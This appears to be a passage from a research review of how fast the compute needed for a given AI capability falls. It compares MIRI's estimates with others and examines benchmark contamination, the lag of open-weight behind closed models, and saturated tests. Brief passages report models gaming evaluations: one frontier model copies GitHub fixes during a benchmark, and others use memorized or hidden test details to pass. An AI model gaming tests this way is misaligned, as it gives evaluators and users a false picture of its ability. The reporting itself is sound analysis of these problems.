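| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 16-fold | 8 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb – Sep 2025 | 4.48 | 30,000-fold | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 0.32 | 2.1-fold | 0 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 1.05 | 11-fold | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 0.75 | 5.7-fold | 0 |

Scher chose the weights by judgement, giving less to the lowest levels and none to the top three. The weighted mean of the slopes is 1.76, or 57-fold a year, which MIRI rounds to 60. The median of all twelve is 1.21, or 16-fold.

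Level 45 has 12% of the weight but contributes 30% of the weighted total. Removing it lowers the weighted mean from 57-fold to 25-fold, and removing level 25 as well lowers it to 17-fold. The median hardly changes in either case, which is a good reason to prefer it.

Level 20 has the most frontier models, eight over 28 months, and gives one of the lowest rates. The rate of 30,000-fold a year at level 45 comes from six models over less than seven months, during which the fitted line falls by a factor of about 330. Level 50 has only two models, released five weeks apart, and the second used about 7% less compute than the first.

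The levels also aren't independent, because a model that scores 45 counts at every lower level too. The frontiers for levels 15, 20 and 25 all end on 15 July 2025, and those for levels 30 to 50 all end on 10 September, probably with one model per date. A single very efficient model, or a single wrong compute figure, can therefore change the slope of several lines at once.

### A check on two Qwen models

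As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B was trained with about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, used 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-eleventh as much, and scored higher when allowed to reason. If required compute falls 60-fold a year, an 11-fold reduction should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend.

This is only one pair, though, and Scher picked it partly because both models were near the least-compute frontier. The smaller model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the larger one. It took 11 times less compute to train, but Scher estimates that running the tests on it cost $38, about 11 times the $3.40 for the larger model.

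### Whether a few inefficient models drive the result

A commenter on the post argued that the high rates came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. When such a model is the first to reach a level, the trend line for required compute starts too high and then falls steeply as ordinary models reach the same level. Grok 3 was the first to reach level 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Scher accepts that methods did not improve tenfold in that week.

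Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The slope at level 45 was still about 3.5, or 3,000-fold a year. The commenter conceded that the original claim was wrong, but thought the mean had dropped a lot given that the rerun really removed only one data point, Grok 3.

A broader version of this test removes each frontier model in turn and redraws the frontier. At level 10, which has only three frontier models, the rate then ranges from 1.2-fold to 10 million-fold a year, but most other levels vary less. Using the lowest slope that any single removal produces at each level, with Scher's weights, still gives a mean of about 22-fold a year. So a rate well above 3-fold doesn't depend on any one model, although one model can easily make the difference between 25-fold and 60-fold.

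The commenter also suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. That would be more useful than a single average, because the second rate would show how long an ability keeps requiring a lot of compute after an efficient company first reaches it. But the data are worst for GPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI's o1, for instance, would probably have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and plausibly with less compute, but it isn't in the data because Epoch AI has no good compute estimate for it. Including it would have made the line at level 45 less steep.

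Missing models also affect the bottom of the table. The lines for levels 5, 10, 15 and 20 all start with GPT-4, which scored 21.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3 in November 2022 but has no compute estimate, so GPT-4 is treated as the first model to reach level 5, though it scored far above it. This probably makes the slope at level 5 too steep. But the commenter expected the absence of closed models to lower the measured rate overall, since some of them would have reached the same levels later with less compute.

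As in Mertens and colleagues' data, errors in the compute figures push the estimated rate up, because a model whose compute is listed much too low is placed on the frontier. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year because the entries for two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, were wrong. Scher found the errors by checking influential models by hand. Using only compute estimates labeled Confident gives a weighted mean of 47-fold a year and a median of 13-fold. Using all estimates, including Speculative ones, gives a weighted mean of 55-fold and a median of 70-fold. With all estimates included, Grok 4 is the first model on the trend lines for the highest capability levels, and the rate at level 50 is 2.6 × 10^16-fold a year.

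The commenter thought the method was unreliable because results like these vary so much with choices that shouldn't matter. Scher replied that the results rule out confidence in any particular number, but that nearly all of them are higher than 3-fold. The two agreed on that last point.

### Whether the scores mean the same thing over time

Artificial Analysis marked some of the scores, mostly for older models, as estimates, without explaining how it made them. Another commenter thought the post should have emphasized this more, because it affects the start of the trend lines. With the trends starting in July 2024, when most scores came from the company's own tests, Scher got a median of 17-fold a year and a weighted mean of 71-fold, so the estimated scores do not seem to inflate the rate.

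A harder problem is that the index was built from tests that were current in 2025. Several of them measure agentic tool use, which hardly any developers were training for when GPT-4 came out. A small model from 2025 can outscore GPT-4 on such an index without matching GPT-4's strengths, such as recalling facts. Scher defends the choice of tests by arguing that people in 2026 will care about the tasks of 2026. That is fair for someone choosing a model, but the choice overstates how quickly the compute needed to create a particular ability falls.

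Later models are also more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or trained on the questions, which Scher accepted as an important limitation. This may have affected the level-25 line. The line starts with Llama 3.1 405B, and one of its key points is EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, which has about 1/340 as many parameters. The commenter who pointed this out had no explanation for it.

Finally, reasoning models get higher scores by writing longer answers, which moves part of the cost from training to use. Scher considers this a minor issue for catastrophic risk, because a single dangerous task would usually cost little. In one study, AI-written cyber exploits cost about $24 per success. The commenter agreed about tasks that cheap, but thought running costs matter for most work people now pay models to do.

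The switch to reasoning can't explain all the high rates, though. The lines for levels 35 and 40 begin on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, so they start with models that already reasoned. Their rates are still 26-fold and 16-fold a year.

### The forecasts for September 2026

Scher's overall estimate, which also takes account of other studies, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. To make it testable, Scher started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025 with an index score given as 65.9 and training compute of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The question was how much compute the cheapest model to score 65 would have taken one year later. Scher offered to bet on the answer. The commenter declined but gave a forecast of their own:

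| Forecaster | Least compute for a score of 65, by 29 September 2026 | 80% interval | Implied fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20-fold (2 to 200) |
| Commenter | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13-fold (4 to 63) |

The two forecasts are very close, though the people who made them disagreed strongly about the method. The commenter added that the index would exaggerate real progress, and so wasn't endorsing 13-fold as the rate at which methods improve.

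The date has passed, but the forecasts can't be scored as written because the index they refer to no longer exists. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three of the index's tests in January, then upgraded three more, removed one and changed the weights in June. It reported that Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 in August and scored 51 a month later on version 4.3, where the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53. If the forecasts are read literally as referring to the version in use just before the deadline, no model of any size reached 65.

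The starting score of 65.9 is also in doubt. LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)*, a page that republishes Artificial Analysis data, lists ten test scores for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp that average only 57. The higher figure may belong to a different version of the model. If so, the forecast would be harder to meet, because the target would be well above what the starting model had achieved. The 16-fold and 60-fold estimates would hardly change, since levels above 45 have no weight in the mean.

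Someone could still settle the matter by running the ten old tests on the small models of 2026. A model trained with as much compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B, 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, would fall inside both intervals if it scored 65. Another option is to use the ECI, which puts old and new models on one scale. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives that model an ECI of 144, so one could instead look for the model that has reached 144 with the least compute. This would require compute estimates for small recent models, which are scarce.

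### Three-fold estimates and what they hold fixed

The 3-fold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The required compute therefore fell 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives roughly 2-fold to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study.

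This study measured how well models predict text after pre-training. It leaves out reasoning training and everything else that developers do afterwards, and its data end before most of MIRI's begin. Its estimate is also less certain than the original interval suggests. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho gives a wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, calculated from updated data. Ho also reports that the researcher Parker Whitfill criticized the study for assuming that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth much faster or up to nine times slower.

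The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, whose central estimate is 6-fold a year, measures the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed ability score, which combines many benchmarks. Its appendix shows how much the estimate depends on k, the gain in ability from more compute. Fitting k to all models instead of to three Llama families gives 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold a year, depending on which frontier is used. Those figures are probably too low, because larger models also tend to be newer, so k includes some of the gain from better methods. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and date together gives 20-fold, but the two effects are hard to separate for the same reason. Adding distilled models, which MIRI's analysis also includes, changes the central estimate only slightly, to 5-fold.

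The same appendix contains a direct test nearly the same as MIRI's. For each narrow band of ability, Ho and colleagues identified the models that had needed less compute than any earlier model in the band, and fitted a line if there were at least three. Ten bands gave rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of 10-fold. Given that spread, MIRI's median of 16-fold, which uses a different index, is effectively the same result.

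Ho and colleagues put this test in an appendix because they had too little data to trust it. Scher objected that their main estimate rests on even less data, since k comes from only twelve models. That is a good reason not to place much confidence in the 6-fold estimate, but it doesn't make the direct test more precise.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the price of running a model instead. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time, using data from April 2024 to October 2025. Then they estimated how fast the resulting price fell for a given score, including only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. It fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, the science test, and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition maths problems.

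Part of that fall comes from competition between companies and from cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models to remove the effect of competition, since any company can host these models and they therefore sell close to cost. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both tests. To remove the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers divided by 1.43, the yearly improvement in hardware prices, which left falls of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year.

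Counting tokens changes the estimate a lot. Scher found that the price per token fell 82-fold a year by the weighted mean. That measure leaves out how many tokens a model writes, and the newer of the two Qwen models wrote about seven times as many as the older one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the similarity between this 3-fold figure and the one from 2024 as agreement between training and use, but it could easily be a coincidence. The two studies cover different years, and developers can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it, so the price of use can fall while training compute rises. The price result also depends on which models are included. With all open-weight models included, the hardware-adjusted price on GPQA Diamond did not fall.

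| Estimate | Fall per year | Range | What is held fixed | What falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | Performance at predicting text | Pre-training compute |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2-fold to 3.3-fold | 1.4 to 7.9 | Score on one benchmark | Price of running open-weight models, net of hardware |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Combined ability score, distilled models excluded | Training compute |
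| Ho and colleagues, direct test | 10-fold | 2 to 400 | Narrow band of the same score | Least training compute |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 | Minimum score on the Artificial Analysis index | Least training compute |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 57-fold | 2 to 30,000 | Same | Same |

The ranges in the first two rows are statistical intervals, while those for the two direct methods show the spread between score levels. The direct methods give the highest rates, as expected, because they follow the best model at each moment and so select extreme cases.

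### Evidence from 2026

Ho's best guess in February 2026, which took MIRI's result into account, was about 10-fold a year. Ho calculates a lower rate, 2-fold to 5-fold a year, from one of the examples behind that guess. In that example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 with about the same training compute.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what score models can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, rather than how much compute a given score requires. They used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used earlier models to fit a curve near the top of the range of scores at each level of compute, then checked whether later models stayed under it. Later models did so on four of the six benchmarks, with an error below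 2%. The attainable score kept rising only in mathematics.

That is hard to reconcile with a general fall of 16-fold a year. Given the relationship between compute and MMLU-Pro score that Mertens and colleagues found, such a fall should raise the score of models trained with the same compute from 50% to about 72% in a year. Both findings can be true if a few exceptional models set MIRI's frontier while most strong models improve slowly. In that case, 16-fold a year is the best rate a follower has achieved, and a typical follower should expect a slower fall.

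The rate may also depend on the amount of compute used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual model behind these rates is wrong because improvements so far have mostly helped large training runs. A rate measured among large models would then be too high for someone with a small budget. The evidence for this is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, but in Ho and colleagues' direct test, the two highest bands of ability had the slowest rates, at 2-fold a year.

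*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes the whole range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year and warns that dangerous models may eventually be trainable on small, unmonitored clusters. How soon that happens depends heavily on the rate. An ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^23 after 6.3 years at 3-fold a year, 2.5 years at 16-fold or 1.7 years at 60-fold.

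The higher rates can't last long, however. If required compute fell 60-fold a year for six years after GPT-4's release, a gaming card could train a model as capable as GPT-4 in about five seconds in 2029. At 16-fold a year, it would take three and a half hours.

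## How contaminated public benchmarks shorten the measured lag

Most of the lags so far depend largely on tests whose questions anyone can download. Developers can accidentally train on those questions, or on close copies, because training data come from the same web where people post and discuss benchmarks. Researchers call this *contamination*. *Benchmark targeting* means tuning a model to the style and content of a known test, without necessarily using its questions. Either can raise a model's score by more than its ability improves, and the measured lag shrinks if followers' scores rise more this way than leaders' scores did.

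A study that Håvard Tveit Ihle (2026) announced in May estimates that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. Contamination and targeting probably explain part of the difference, but it is unclear how much, because most of the known flaws in the data bias the result in the same direction and closed models also show signs of contamination.

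### One clock for private and public benchmarks

Ihle and colleagues, in *How far behind are open models?*, used nine public benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and eight private ones. The private ones include FrontierMath, two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that Ihle runs. The method has five steps:

1. Mark thresholds on each benchmark's scale, usually 5 percentage points apart.
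2. Start a clock when a closed model first crosses a threshold.
3. Stop it when an open-weight model first crosses the same threshold.
4. Date the resulting lag to the open-weight model's release.
5. Discard the lag if some untested model would probably have crossed first and changed it much, and count each pair of models only once per benchmark.

OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of them on 20 January 2025. Each threshold that both models crossed counts as a 4.3-month lag for January 2025. Because each lag is dated to when the open-weight model catches up, thresholds that no open-weight model has crossed yet don't bias the current figure.

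The result can still be longer than the backward-looking lag. When a model jumps over several thresholds at once, the lag ends at all of them, including some that the frontier passed long before it reached the model's own level. A reader asked why Kimi K2.5 had produced a 10-month lag on ARC-AGI-2 when it wasn't that far behind, and the reply was that the gap at that threshold did last ten months. Such jumps are more likely when a benchmark's owner tests few open-weight models, which probably affects private benchmarks more because outsiders can't fill in the missing results. The fifth step is meant to catch these cases, but it depends on guessing how untested models would have scored.

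The study has about 110 data points. Both lags were smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and have grown since. Ihle and colleagues see the similar trend on two separate sets of benchmarks as a sign that it is real. The range of lags on public benchmarks also agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of four months, or six under the stricter rule, but this is weak confirmation because nearly all the scores come from Epoch AI's own collection.

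Kimi K2 illustrates the difference. According to the reader who asked about Kimi K2.5, the research organisation METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, put a November 2025 Kimi K2 model level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was by then more than eight months old. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts Kimi K2 Thinking, released that month, 3.6 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about three months of frontier progress.

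Ihle and colleagues suspect that open-weight developers fail to filter all the benchmark data from their training data, tune their models to the tests, or both. They also speculate that the lag is longer on real work than on private benchmarks, because large developers of closed models have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

### Other reasons for a longer private lag

Ihle and colleagues describe most of the problems in the table themselves.

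| Feature of the data | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems | Lengthens the private lag |
| ARC-AGI questions pass through closed companies' own services during testing | Lengthens the private lag |
| Private benchmarks run open-weight models on outside hosts, which may degrade them | Lengthens the private lag |
| Every open-weight crossing on Humanity's Last Exam uses a self-reported score | Probably shortens the public lag |
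| Most benchmarks test more closed models, so a lucky score is more likely on that side | Lengthens both lags |
| Many scores from 2023 and 2024 are self-reported | Unclear, and mostly affects early lags |
| Claude Opus 4.7 judged which data points to keep | Unclear |

The first four all widen the difference between the private and public lags, so contamination and targeting can't explain the full four months. For instance, if OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, a private benchmark, contaminated its closed models' results and raised their scores, those models crossed thresholds too early, which made the measured lag too long.

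To keep their questions from leaking, owners of private benchmarks often avoid the developer's service and test open-weight models through other companies that promise not to keep the data. A bug or a poor setting at one of these hosts can make the model perform slightly worse. Comparing several hosts reveals large faults but may miss small ones. Running the same public test on the developer's service and on an outside host would check for this directly. Epoch AI's data list Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 under both kinds of service, but give only one ECI for each model.

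The AI model's judgements are harder to assess. Ihle and colleagues published its reasons and overruled it in several cases, always to include a data point it had rejected. These changes could have introduced a bias, though nothing suggests in which direction.

The two groups of benchmarks also test different skills. Reasoning benchmarks show the longest lag of any category, but all three are private, so the study can't separate the effect of privacy from the effect of the skill being tested. Even with no leaked answers in its training data, an open-weight model could be nine months behind on unfamiliar puzzles and five months behind on exam questions.

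Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks the leading Chinese developers probably focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading US ones because they want to appear close behind. He names WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as unusual tests on which open-weight models are far behind. But he calls it naive to think that overfitting to benchmarks is the only reason these models seem close to the frontier.

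### Converting inflated scores into months and compute

If the frontier gains g ECI points a year, and inflation adds i points to the follower's score and j to the score of the leader it matches, then

measured lag = true lag − 12(i − j)/g

If contamination adds 3 points to the low-compute model's score and none to the frontier model's, it shortens the measured lag by 2.6 months when scores rise 14 points a year. At the older pace of 6 points a year, it would shorten the lag by six months. If contamination adds 3 points to both scores, the measured lag doesn't change.

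For score inflation alone to make a nine-month lag look like five months, it would have to raise the follower's index score by about 4.7 points more than the leader's. That is a lot for an index built from many benchmarks. On the two example benchmarks in Epoch AI's methodology, even 3 index points correspond to a rise from 50% to 56% on one and from 50% to 65% on the other, and the follower would need gains of that kind on most of the tests it took.

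Contamination gives followers an advantage even if all developers are equally careless about it. The first model to cross a threshold often does so soon after the benchmark comes out. A follower is trained months later, when the web has more copies of the questions and more discussion of the answers, and its developer has had more time to tune for the test.

Inflation affects compute ratios too. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a normalised MMLU-Pro score. Suppose leaked questions raise a model's score from 60% to 70%:

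ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.44

10^(0.44/0.79) = 3.6

The model scores as if it had been trained with 3.6 times its actual compute, so a compute ratio based on its score is 3.6 times too high. That makes the catch-up rate 1.9 times too high over a lag of two years and 13 times too high over a lag of six months. Contamination can therefore badly distort a catch-up rate while shortening the lag by only a few months.

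### Training on the test deliberately

Controlled experiments show that inflation of this size is easy to produce. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in three ways and testing each version on six maths and science benchmarks:

| Fine-tuning data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% |
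| About 13,700 examples, including three copies of all six benchmarks | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% |

Using the MMLU-Pro coefficient, the rise from 42.5% to 53.3% looks like the effect of about 3.5 times the training compute, though this is only a rough guide because the tests are different. With about a ninetieth as many examples, the contaminated model also got more than half the benefit of the 1.2 million clean ones. On one competition test, AMC23, it did no better than the first model.

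*Gaperon* (2025) describes a suite of English and French models, one of which the developers deliberately contaminated with benchmark data late in training. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored about as well on benchmarks as the leading models it was compared with, but not much better. As the share of benchmark data rose to half of the training mix, the model's benchmark scores rose, but an AI judge rated its stories lower for coherence, style and originality.

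Leaked benchmark data don't always raise scores. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares two matched versions trained on 100 billion tokens, with and without benchmark data in the mix. Removing the benchmark data lowered scores substantially on some tests, including DROP, which tests reading comprehension, but both versions scored close to zero on a set of hard programming problems. The drops may overstate the effect of memorisation, because the developers also removed the benchmarks' official training questions, which can teach a model something useful.

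### Old questions and new ones

The usual way to check whether a finished model's score is inflated is to write new questions as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, by having people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. Other people could barely tell the two sets apart and solved slightly more of the new problems in 15 minutes (4.4 compared with 4.1), so a model that scores lower on GSM1k is unlikely to do so because the problems are harder.

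The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse at almost every size, while the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral took special care to avoid contamination with only its largest model, and think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems in general, whether or not they have seen the answers. If so, the same leak inflates a small model's score more than a large one's, which would make small models seem to catch up sooner than they do.

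The GSM1k results also suggest that leaked questions explain only part of the overfitting. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K text, a sign that it was in their training data, tended to have larger drops in accuracy on GSM1k, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfit models showed little sign of having been trained on the questions. Its developers had trained it with feedback on each step of a solution, which may have leaked information about the correct reasoning. The Llemma models had a few of the questions in their training data but showed almost no drop.

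Even so, Microsoft's Phi-2 solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2's public benchmark scores had overstated its ability, but it had still caught up with the larger model on this kind of problem.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of memorisation. They gave models the first 60% of each problem, including those in MATH-500, and checked whether the models could complete the rest word for word. MATH-500 comes from the same collection as MATH Level 5, one of the public benchmarks in the lag study.

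| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of truncated MATH-500 problems, but only 2% of those from LiveMathBench. Training it with random rewards improved its MATH-500 score, but only correct rewards gave a steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. This suggests that the MATH-500 gain from random rewards did not reflect greater ability. The contrast with Llama also shows that contamination varies a lot among open-weight models of similar size.

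This casts some doubt on the cases where one model matched another with much less compute. Qwen2.5-72B and Phi-4 used less compute than GPT-4 and scored 3.4 and 5.2 ECI points higher, but both come from families with signs of contamination or overfitting on maths tests. Wu and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, and Zhang and colleagues tested earlier Phi models, so neither study shows how much of those margins comes from contamination or overfitting.

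Many other researchers have rewritten existing questions or generated new ones. *Test of Time* (2025) reviews several such studies and reports that all of them found lower scores on the new versions. Rewriting can also make a question harder or less clear, so a drop doesn't always mean contamination. The human solve rates in GSM1k help to rule out this other explanation.

### Contamination in closed models

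Closed models have the same problem, and they are harder to check when the company keeps its training data secret. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bugs in public software projects, so the bugs and their fixes were already on the web.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three closed models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID number. In another, GPT-5.2 used memorized release notes from a later version of the software to infer that it should add a setting that the hidden tests required but the task didn't mention.

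The audit also examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 often failed. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model without prior knowledge of the benchmark might not score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. At that rate of one point a month, a trailing model that remembers the answers to another 4% of the tasks shortens its measured lag by four months.

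OpenAI didn't test any open-weight models this way, so the audit doesn't show whether closed or open-weight models gained more from contamination. If closed models gained more, the lag measured on this benchmark would be too long instead of too short.

Models can also find answers during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those solutions held up. The 114 lost tasks equal about 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark. Blocking web access prevents this copying but doesn't remove what the model remembers from training.

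### Open-weight models in 2026

Contamination differs greatly even among recent open-weight models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) covers four base models, which have had only pre-training. Each model received a few solved examples and a new question, and could keep writing after it answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark with the correct answers. The study counted a question as leaked only if the model's text matched the whole question and its answer, then recalculated the average score over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong.

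| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked share of HumanEval, a programming test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 96% |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 74% |
| Tencent's Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 9% |

Correcting the averages moves ERNIE from first place to last. The corrected averages probably understate its ability, because it could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. However, the method misses questions that a model remembers but doesn't write out.

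Contamination is a particular problem for lag studies because they look for the first open-weight model to reach a given score. If one developer in four has badly contaminated data, its model is likely to be the first to reach that score, even if the other three have clean data. Contamination can therefore shorten the measured lag substantially even when the typical model has little of it.

The leaks also vary by test. ERNIE reproduced 35% of GPQA's main set and 80% of GSM8K, but only 0.4% of MMLU-Pro and none of MATH-500. The other three models reproduced no complete questions from GPQA or MMLU-Pro.

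Newly written tasks give a better comparison between open-weight and closed models. DeepSWE has 113 coding tasks written from scratch, which, as Epoch AI notes, limits contamination. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE and Kimi K2.6 scored 24%. This 46-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks that public tests had overstated Kimi K2.6's ability, because DeepSWE also produces wide gaps among closed models. GPT-5.4 scored 56%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero despite getting 39% on SWE-Bench Pro.

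A fit of the log-odds of DeepSWE scores to ECI, using the six closed models listed with nonzero scores, predicts a score of about 31% for a model with Kimi K2.6's ECI. Kimi K2.6 scored 24%, a shortfall equivalent to about 2 ECI points, or less than two months. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell much further below the fit's prediction, scoring 28% instead of about 50%, so Kimi K2.6's shortfall could easily be chance.

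A new benchmark soon becomes familiar to models. By November, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had tested two newer Chinese models on 89 DeepSWE tasks and on modified versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the modified ones, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% and 62.5%. Some of the drop could be because the modified tasks are harder. The study didn't test any closed models on the modified tasks, so it can't show whether their scores would have dropped less.

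There are also signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had seen hidden test rules. When one task asked for a piece of music in the style of Bach, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, although the instructions didn't mention them. It stated such rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

Other tests with some protection against contamination also show open-weight models close to the leaders. SWE-rebench, which keeps collecting new software bugs, ranked the open-weight GLM-4.7 alongside GPT-5.1-codex. GLM-4.7 is 5 points below GPT-5.1 on the ECI, so it did better on the newer tasks than its ECI score suggests. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on questions about company annual reports, a less obvious target for developers than the well-known exams. Claude Opus 4.6 had the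 highest accuracy, at 88.4%, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 came third.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 blocks web access and repairs or removes the flawed tasks that Dan and colleagues found. On its 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 45, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 and Claude Opus 5 solved 50. The small gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra suggests that Kimi K3's coding ability doesn't come only from broken tests or copied fixes. But the tasks come from a public benchmark, so any of these models could have learned some solutions in training.

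## Saturated benchmarks and the choice of threshold

A trailing model can appear to match the leading one even on a test with no leaked questions, because no model can score above 100%. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published scores for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both scored 96% on problems from a Princeton mathematics competition, but on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%.

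The measured lag and compute ratio also depend on which score a study uses as its threshold and how it treats thresholds that no follower has reached yet.

### The same gap on an easy test and a hard one

Here is an invented example. Two models have abilities of 150 and 158, and their expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25(ability − difficulty)))

The ECI uses the same kind of curve. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, the leader is about seven months ahead. Both models take two 198-question tests, each the size of GPQA Diamond.

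| | Test of difficulty 135 | Test of difficulty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower (ability 150) | 97.7% | 50% |
| Leader (ability 158) | 99.7% | 88% |
| Difference, percentage points | 2.0 | 38 |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.1 | 4.2 |

On the easier test the models differ by about four questions, or 1.7 standard errors, which is below the 1.96 researchers usually require to rule out chance. The gap is real, but a test of this size would detect it only about four times in ten. On the harder test the difference is nine standard errors.

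Even a leader with an ability of 180, more than two years ahead of the follower, would score only 2.3 percentage points higher on the easier test.

The flat top of the curve also makes it hard to work out a model's ability from its score. At a score of 50%, one standard error in the score corresponds to 0.6 ability points, or about two weeks of frontier progress. At 99.7% it corresponds to 5 points, or more than four months.

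### How many benchmarks are saturated

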